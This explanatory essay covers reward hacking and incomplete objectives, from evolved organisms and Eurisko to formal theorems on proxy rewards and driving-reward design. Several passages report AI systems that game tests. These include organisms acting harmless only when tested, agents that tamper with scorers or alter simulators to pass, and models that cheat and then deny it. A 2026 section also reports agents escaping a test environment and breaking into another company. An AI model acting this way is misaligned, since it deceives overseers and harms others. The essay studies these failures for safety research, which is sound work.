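Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those numbers, so they looked harmless in the test and then reproduced quickly in the main environment. He told the story in Discover (2005), where he described the organisms as playing dead and said he couldn't get them to stop adapting.

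For his first patch, he drew the test numbers at random from the same distribution as in the main environment, so that organisms could no longer recognise the test. This helped, but reproduction rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of getting through the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards.

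Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. The earlier rules had judged a mutant by a single test, and an organism could behave differently afterwards. The final rule directly targeted faster reproduction in the environment where Ofria wanted to prevent it.

This happened without any organism working it out. Mutations occurred at random, and organisms that did badly in the test were deleted. Mutations spread if they let organisms do well in the test and also reproduce quickly outside it.

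Lehman and colleagues collected other cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Peter Krcah tried to breed creatures that jump, and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that scored highly without moving. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Creatures evolved with a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked off and fell head first so that the foot swung up into the air. They scored nearly ten times better, still without jumping.

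In another case, William Punch worked with physicists to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model to prevent this, the next result broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

But many of the patches in the collection did work. One team used evolution to repair faulty software and limited how much processor time a program could use. This produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time. After further changes to the scoring and the rules, the team got programs that worked properly. In a video game, robots wriggled up walls instead of walking around them, but they walked around once the developers fixed the underlying bug. Lehman and colleagues selected surprising stories from 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how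 often patches fail.

### Eurisko

Another early case comes from *EURISKO* (1983), in which Lenat describes a program he wrote at Stanford University that could invent and test its own rules of thumb. He used it to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame in which each player had a budget of a trillion credits and over a hundred pages of rules about what the money could buy. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which gives around 10⁵⁰ possible designs, and a fleet could include up to 100 different designs. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to work out the best fleet, which they believed was about 20 enormous ships.

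Eurisko started with a fleet of that kind, changed it, simulated battles and kept the versions that won. Its final fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also exploited details of the rules that made no sense in real warfare. A hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit still left enough crew.

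The fleet also included a tiny ship that no normal enemy could hit. If a battle went badly, this ship could keep fighting while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could start again. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent surrendered. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the tournament.

The organisers changed the rules to remove the features Eurisko had exploited. They banned repairs, for instance, which made the tiny ship almost useless. Lenat told Johnson (*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 1984) that the final rules came out only a week or so before the 1982 event. Eurisko won again, this time with a fleet made up mostly of very fast, unarmoured ships.

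Many of the old designs were now illegal, but Eurisko still had the general lessons drawn from them. One was that the best design is usually close to an extreme without reaching it. This led it quickly to a ship with almost no defence, which decided the 1982 final. The new rules also created new loopholes. A damaged ship could slow down the whole fleet, so in one design the damaged ship fired on itself and sank.

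Eurisko is a better example of the next best strategy than of the nearest one, because the second fleet was in some ways the opposite of the first. The program also had help from Lenat, who looked through the night's results every morning, threw out rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the 1981 win and Eurisko with about 40 percent. He wanted to win the tournament, so the loopholes served his purpose. They were a problem only for the organisers, who had hoped for a more realistic naval battle.

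Lenat wrote in 1983 that he was looking forward to that year's rules. But he later told Johnson that the organisers had said they would end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won again, so he withdrew it. The organisers had stopped Eurisko from winning without finding a complete set of rules.

### Would anyone build such a system?

In a comment under Yudkowsky's article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely accepted the argument but doubted that it would matter much. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise some goal and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a design was so plainly hopeless. He expected reasonable people to be working on designs that didn't need an explicit statement of the goal.

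This was too optimistic about what developers would do. Many now use reward models so that they don't have to write the goal down, but they also still add penalties for cheating they have caught in language models. Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the problem would come back in any system that searches hard enough for a maximum over a rich domain.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested treating the patches as examples to learn from. Suppose a cleaning robot rushes about and knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. The owner adds blue vases to the ban, then red ones, then black ones with enamel. A sensible robot would infer from these patches that it shouldn't break any vases. Even the first patch requires some ability to generalise, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any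 room and any light.

Armstrong hoped that an AI with enough patches of different kinds could infer even a rule as remote from vases as "don't imprison small children". He left open whether this would work, and whether the AI might instead learn to manipulate the person writing the patches.

Several rules can fit the same patches. The delivery robot's designer has banned it from hitting people, from making them jump aside and from driving over cables. The robot could infer that it should not make life worse for the people in the building, which would rule out false fire alarms. It could also infer that it should keep its distance from people and cables, which fits all three patches equally well but allows the alarms.

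A preference for simple rules helps with the vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the simplest rule is not always the one the designer meant. If a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is a very simple description of what earns reward.

Yudkowsky may have been right to expect that no set of examples written by people would cover every dimension of what they value, but the proposal can be useful without complete coverage. By the condition above, the inferred rule has to cover only the harmful behaviours that outscore the best safe one. A patch that covers only its own example removes one of these behaviours, and a patch that generalises a little removes more.

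### Making the domain smaller

The argument is much weaker where a designer can check all the alternatives. A robot on a fixed track, with a speed limiter and no access to the alarm system, can do so little that a designer can check all of it. These limits also rule out newly learned behaviours like E, because a better learning algorithm can't find options the robot physically doesn't have. A designer can achieve something similar in software with a list of permitted actions, the direction Yudkowsky favoured.

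Limiting an agent's options makes it less useful. People want to use agents in offices, on roads and on the internet because they can handle situations nobody has listed. Limiting the options is still worthwhile even when it doesn't make a complete check possible, because penalties don't have to cover the harmful routes it removes.

### Motives that are not only about outcomes

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, questions the idea of an AI that cares only about results. An honest person asks whether a statement would be a lie and, if so, doesn't make it. They don't calculate how to minimise the total number of lies in the world. Carlsmith hopes that an AI could follow instructions in the same way, rejecting actions that break them even if breaking them now would lead to better obedience later.

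Such a constraint filters out unacceptable actions, and the AI then chooses among the rest by other criteria. If the filter is only a list of banned actions, it is equivalent to a very large penalty, and the outcome in the robot example is the same. The filter helps only if the AI has a concept, such as honesty or harm, that applies correctly to actions nobody listed.

Carlsmith thinks this is achievable even if the AI's concept differs somewhat from the human one. Rejecting harmful actions seems to him more like recognising cats in new photographs than producing the most catlike image possible. Recognising cats takes a less exact concept, because producing the most catlike image pushes the concept to its limits.

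But Carlsmith accepts that the filter may not be enough if the AI is also trying hard to achieve something. An AI with a strong motive not to lie and a goal that lying would serve may find another harmful route that doesn't quite count as lying. He regards this as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is deciding how much weight to give the constraint. If it has too little, the goal overrides it, and if it has too much, the AI becomes too cautious to be useful. He doubts that absolute prohibitions are a good idea.

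The risk then depends heavily on how many harmful actions would serve the goal. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts one harmful action in 1,000, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one is about 1 percent if there are 10 such actions, 63 percent if there are 1,000, and nearly 100 percent if there are 10,000. Carlsmith makes the same point without numbers. He worries most about an AI so powerful that it has very many ways to take control, and he thinks that worry would apply even if the AI had perfectly human ethics. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability whose developers have closed off most of the dangerous options.

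His argument is about an AI's motives once it is in use. During training, the training algorithm also searches for whatever scores well, and it can change those motives. Suppose the delivery robot starts out with a sound idea of harm and refuses to frighten people. The refusal may survive if the robot never tries driving at anyone, because it then never receives the higher score for doing so. But if it occasionally drives at someone, it scores higher than it would have by slowing down, and training makes it more likely to do so again.

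## What theory proves about incomplete objectives

The delivery robot did harm whenever an unlisted harmful behaviour outscored the best safe one. Its scores were made up, so they don't show how common this is. Economists and computer scientists have proved several general results about incomplete objectives. Some are alarming, and how far they apply depends heavily on their assumptions.

### Pay for measured work

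In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how to pay someone who divides their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is teaching, where test scores measure basic skills fairly well but nobody has a good measure of curiosity or creative thinking.

Suppose a teacher on a flat salary is happy to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how those hours are split between test practice and open discussion. The school can ask for 20 hours of each and expect to get them. If the school then pays a £1 bonus for the improvement in test scores that each hour of practice produces, every hour of discussion costs the teacher £1 in lost bonus, so the teacher earns most by spending all the time on test practice. A teacher who enjoys discussion would resist a small bonus but might give in to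 a larger one.

Holmström and Milgrom showed that if two tasks compete for the same effort and the unmeasured one is essential, the best contract can be a flat wage, even when the other task is easy to measure. A fine for poor test scores would distort a teacher's work in the same way as a bonus for good ones.

A flat wage works only because many people do a reasonable job without a bonus. A reinforcement learning agent would learn nothing from a flat reward, so its designer has to reward some behaviour more than other behaviour. Training may then teach the agent to neglect whatever the reward leaves out.

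### A proxy that covers only some of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how bad this can get when an AI system optimises an incomplete proxy without limit. They call the designer "the human" and the system "the robot", and they assume the following:

- The world has several attributes that the human values. True value, U, rises whenever one of them rises and the others stay the same.
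- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute, always favours more of those it includes, and never changes.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the highest value the world allows.

Take an example with two attributes, speed x and care y, where resources limit their sum: x + y ≤ 0. Let true value be

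U = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

Each extra unit of speed or care is worth half as much as the one before, and each further unit lost does twice as much damage as the last. The proxy measures only speed. The robot starts slow and very careful, then gives up one unit of care for each unit of speed it gains.

| Speed (the proxy) | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.25 |
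| 4 | −4 | −14.06 |
| 6 | −6 | −62.02 |
| 10 | −10 | about −1,022 |

At first, more speed is a real improvement. After the second row, the robot gives up care that is worth more than the speed it gains, but the proxy keeps rising at the same rate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

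They also found that true value can fall without limit exactly when, for any level of true value, the possible states that are at least that good lie within a bounded region (technically, they form a compact set). Any state far enough away in any direction is then either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns often make this condition hold, as in the example. The condition fails if U = 2x + y, because a unit of speed is then always worth more than the unit of care given up for it, so the robot can keep making that trade without doing any harm.

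True value can fall below a given level only if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If care could not fall below −1, the robot would stop at a speed of 1 with a true value of −0.5, which is better than the −2.25 it started from. The theorem therefore applies only when somebody could lose a great deal of something the proxy ignores.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure.

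Suppose the two attributes in the proxy, revenue and engagement, start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss whichever two attributes they put in the proxy. The loss in this example is modest because pushing an attribute below zero would free no further resources.

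### What one more penalty changes

The example with speed and care can be extended to a third attribute, quiet. All three share the same limit, x + y + z ≤ 0, and true value is U = 3 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ − 2⁻ᶻ. After some collisions, the designer adds a heavy penalty for letting care fall below zero. The robot then leaves care at zero and gains speed by giving up quiet, which the penalty doesn't cover. At a speed of 6, quiet is at −6 and true value is −62.02, the same as when the robot gave up care.

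The penalty helps when there is a limit to how far each attribute can fall. If neither care nor quiet can fall below −3, a robot with no penalties lowers both to −3, and true value falls to about −13. If a penalty protects care, only quiet falls to −3, and true value ends at about −6.1. With such limits, each added penalty reduces the possible damage, but without them, omitting a single attribute is enough to ruin the outcome.

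Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a human who can replace the proxy as the robot works. In the worst case, the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the robot is instead "efficient", meaning it gives up an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy gains from it, the human can guarantee steady improvement by always rewarding the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. In the two-attribute example, this means rewarding speed until both attributes reach zero and then stopping.

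This requires the human to know how much each attribute matters at the moment, including those outside the proxy. The robot also has to change the world slowly enough for the human to intervene in time, so adding a penalty after an accident is not enough.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to calculate how much information a safe objective would need. They studied fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent achieved them. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code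 still passes, and the risk of a huge blackout rises.

A designer could penalise both tricks after noticing them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a patch can usually rule out any particular failure that somebody has identified. They think the difficulty is that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

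information ≥ D / p

D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each possible outcome has some chance of being one that a highly capable agent could bring about, and p is the highest of these chances. Dividing by p matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to rank a great many of them sensibly.

For example, if the true reward ranges from 0 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal typically scores 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For the coding agent, one outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions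 of outcomes.

This theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. That is untrue of people, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second version of the theorem lets outcomes form groups of equal value, and p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach. But if a broad group such as "the power stays on and the safety limits stay in place" can nearly always be reached, p is close to 1 and the required information shrinks to a few bits. The strength of the result therefore depends on how broadly people's preferences generalise, which the theorem doesn't establish.

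### Rewards that never mislead

A different approach is to ask which proxies are completely safe to improve. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

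Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner, and it only decides which rooms to clean. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen may leave the kitchen dirty, but it is unhackable because a higher proxy score never goes with a lower true score. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

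Skalse and colleagues conclude that leaving things out of this proxy is safe only if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. That standard is hard for a list of dangers to meet, because a hundred small omitted harms can together outweigh a large listed one.

The two-room proxy also fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleaning nothing else, averages 0.5 on both, so it scores higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

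This is an instance of their main theorem. Two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. An agent that can choose at random can adjust those frequencies by small amounts in many directions. Unless the two rewards rank every such adjustment the same way, or one reward's return never changes, some adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. The theorem also holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

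Any incomplete list of penalties that changes the ranking of policies therefore gives a hackable proxy, unless the proxy gives every policy the same return. A complete list with one penalty slightly too small also gives a hackable proxy, so the definition covers both dangerous proxies and nearly perfect ones without separating them.

If a set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has a useful unhackable proxy, meaning another reward that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently but never reverses a preference. A company choosing between ten finished models, for example, needs a proxy that avoids reversals in only 45 pairs. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but the company can't use the theorem to find one without knowing the true reward.

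A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. The definition counts cases where a policy scores low on the proxy but very high on the true reward, however unlikely training is to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a proxy that undervalues doing so is not much of a worry. They recommend taking this likelihood into account for each policy.

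### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the path that training takes. They represent each policy as a point in space, with one coordinate for every state-action pair. Each coordinate is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the further a point lies in that direction, the higher the policy's return.

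The proxy and the true reward can be treated as vectors. Once the parts of each that no policy can affect are removed, the angle between them measures how much they disagree. At 0°, they rank all policies the same way. At any angle below 90°, moving in the direction of the proxy also raises the true reward.

But the agent eventually reaches a face of the solid, which marks the limit of what any policy can do. It then has to move along the face in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. Suppose the angle between the two rewards is 60°, and the path turns a further 45° away from the true reward at the face. Before the turn, each unit of movement raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. After the turn, each unit raises the proxy by 0.71 but lowers the true reward by 0.26.

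This explains how a proxy can work well for much of training and then fail once the agent has used up the improvements that serve both rewards, even though neither reward has changed. It also explains why some proxies never fail in this way. For example, if the face had turned the path 45° towards the true reward, each unit of movement would have raised the true reward by 0.97.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping in time. It needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the rewards. Training should stop at the first step where

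(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · ‖R₁‖

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector after the same correction. In the example this length is 1 and sin 60° is 0.87. The agent gains 1 per unit of movement in the interior, so training continues. On the face it gains 0.71, so training stops.

The rule would stop at the same point even if the face turned the path towards the true reward, because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. The agent would then miss a large improvement. In tests on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but using it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

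The hard part for a designer with an incomplete list is choosing θ. Someone who has overlooked a danger will tend to overestimate how close the proxy is to the true reward, and so may choose a θ that is too small for the guarantee to hold.

Penalties change the angle between the proxy and the true reward, but larger penalties don't always make it smaller. Suppose each step is either useful work, worth 1, or one of two harms, A and B, each worth −1. If we ignore the correction for what policies can affect, a proxy that rewards only the work is 55° from the true reward. Adding a penalty of 1 for A reduces the angle to 35°, but a penalty of 50 brings it back up to 54°, because the proxy is then almost entirely about avoiding A. The larger penalty may well stop A, but by this measure the proxy is hardly a better guide to everything else than it was with no penalty.

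### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. An incomplete set of penalties can produce all four, though for different reasons.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the proxy and the goal are related but not identical, so picking the highest score partly selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. When a reward penalises only listed harms, the top-scoring policy that avoids every penalty may get part of its score from a harm nobody listed. Any incomplete list has this problem to some degree, though it can be mild.

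In the **extremal** variant, strong optimisation reaches situations unlike those in which the proxy was a good guide. This variant best fits the dangers that designers fail to foresee. The delivery robot's penalties were adequate for all the behaviour anyone had seen until it discovered the fire alarm. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes so sharply.

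In the **causal** case, the proxy and the goal go together without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. A penalty can fail in the same way when the designer foresees a danger but penalises only a sign of it. Hard braking often accompanies near misses, but a robot that avoids a braking penalty by not braking becomes more dangerous.

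In the **adversarial** case, a person or agent actively games the measure. With a penalty, this means evading the detector while continuing the harmful behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied models that were not expected to be capable of this, and warned that the trends it measured might break down for models that were. Penalising a longer list of behaviours doesn't help if the agent can deceive the detector for every item on it.

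A regressional or extremal failure can waste effort or do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. Long tails, in which very large errors are not very rare, make the harmful form more likely.

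Suppose the proxy is accurate to within 10 points for nearly all policies, but overrates one in a million by 1,000 points because it misses a serious harm. A search through 100 policies will almost certainly find none of these. A search through 10 million will find about ten and choose one of them. If the designer then penalises that policy, about nine remain.

### Do stronger optimisers exploit more?

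This reasoning suggests that a better optimiser will make more use of any given flaw. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of this. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks and trained agents on them, mainly varying the size of the agent's neural network. They then scored the agents on the reward they had defined as the true one.

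| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
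| Riverraid (Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Measures health risk, not the cost of care | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. It was rewarded for average speed, a proxy for the true aim of short journeys. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road instead. The cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the passengers in the stopped cars went nowhere. Pan and colleagues found four such sudden shifts, which extending the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted.

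In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even for trained agents that were exploiting the difference between them. So a designer can't rule out this kind of exploitation by checking that the two rewards are correlated.

The shooting penalty had mixed results. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for firing. Larger networks fired less and steered better, and they scored more points in the game because they flew past more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on, so it could survive for a long time without shooting.

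Pan and colleagues wrote the nine proxies to be flawed, so the five failures don't show how often proxies fail in general. Some of the failures also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Longer training also lowered the true reward under the proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, although larger networks did not.

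By late 2026, the evidence no longer fits a simple rule that stronger models cheat more. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives further rates, including those for Anthropic's Claude models.

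| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In Gray Swan's test, some of the most capable models available cheated least. This is consistent with the results of Pan and colleagues, who kept each flawed reward fixed and varied the strength of the optimiser. The models Gray Swan tested come from different companies, which trained them on different rewards and probably put different amounts of work into preventing cheating. A stronger optimiser can exploit a given flaw more but still cheat less overall if its developer has removed enough flaws. The comparison doesn't show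 how much penalties contributed to the low rates.

A low rate on these tasks may also not carry over to others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A rate also does not measure how serious each case is. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

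## How designers arrive at an incomplete list

The theorems start from a proxy that already leaves something out. In practice a designer has to write that proxy, and how they write it strongly affects which dangers they list. Self-driving cars are a good case study because everyone agrees that a crash is bad and every designer thinks of it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward and training set-up.

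### When crashing scores higher than staying parked

Their simplest test takes two drives that nobody would rank differently and checks whether the reward ranks them the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking place. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where a crash matters less.)

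Another of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. Its reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and a little more for speed, and deducted up to 2 points each for moving onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. It also had a collision penalty, but a collision that wrecked the car cost only 0.00002 points, which the car could earn back by driving 0.02 millimetres. Knox and colleagues estimated these returns for a route of 1 km:

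| Drive | Return |
|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 |
| Crashes after 500 m | 501 |
| Reaches the destination | 1,003 |

So a harm can be on the list and still have almost no effect. The penalty would have to exceed 501 points for a guaranteed crash to score worse than staying parked. A completed drive scores twice as much as a crash, so training still favours a car that can finish safely. But if the car can't drive safely, training favours driving anyway.

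### How much risk a reward accepts

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above a certain crash. But setting off is a gamble, and a reward can pass the first test while accepting terrible odds. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the indifference point, the chance p of finishing the trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

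In the worked example, staying parked returns −5, a successful trip 10 and a crash −10. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and parking have the same expected return when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25. A car that completes one trip in four and crashes on the other three therefore does as well on average as a parked car, and any car with a better record does better by driving. If the route is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, a car at the break-even rate covers 2.5 km for every three crashes, or 0.83 km per collision.

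One of the two rewards that passed the first test was for crossing a junction. It gave 1 point for reaching the other side and deducted 10 points for a collision and 0.01 for each time step. Its indifference point is about 0.83, so a car that crashed on one crossing in six would score as well as one that never moved. The strictest of the nine rewards allowed about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often. Holding a car to even that crash rate would require a penalty of about two million points per crash in the CARLA reward.

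These figures depend on assumptions about routes and speeds, and they describe the rewards as written, not how often the trained cars crashed. But the gaps are so large that better assumptions would hardly close them.

### Why designers keep the penalty small

A designer who set the penalty for a crash at two million points might end up with a car that never moves. Even a penalty of 1,000 points can have this effect. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10 points and staying parked is worth 0. A learner that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 points, so it does better by staying parked. That is sensible for such a bad driver, but a parked car gets no practice and so never improves. Driving scores higher than parking only once the car crashes on fewer than about 1 percent of trips.

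If the designer changes the crash penalty to −50, the same learner averages +4 points and keeps driving. This solves the training problem, but driving now scores higher on average than parking for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

Knox and colleagues accept that large penalties can have this effect, but they don't think it justifies keeping the penalty small permanently. A designer can instead begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper size as the driving improves.

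### Attributes that nobody included

A good reward for driving must cover progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Knox and colleagues warn that leaving out one of these "implicitly expresses indifference" to it, a phrase from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. If the reward omits comfort, two drives that differ only in comfort receive the same score, and training will favour harsh acceleration whenever it gets the car there sooner.

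Some attributes are missing because they are hard to write down. A designer could reward progress as the fraction of the route covered, but this would give the same average score to a taxi that always drops people halfway and a taxi that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Traffic law is even harder to score, because breaking it can lead to lost money, time in court or time in prison, which have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest converting every outcome into money, as the US Department of Transportation did when it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. This would help designers set the weights, but they would still have to think of each outcome.

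Designers often put driving advice into the reward. Thirteen of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used shaping terms, such as penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. A penalty for changing lanes also applies to a car that moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers closely, and none separated its advice from its true reward or discussed a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

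### Tuning by trial and error

Eight groups of researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Each group wrote a weighted sum of attributes, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the weights or attributes until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues noticed no spectacular loopholes in the published work, perhaps because the designers had already seen them and adjusted the rewards to remove them.

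Tuning a reward on trial agents is a reasonable way to find faults, but it reveals only the faults those agents show while the designer is watching. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, which gives it time to discover behaviour that nobody saw during tuning.

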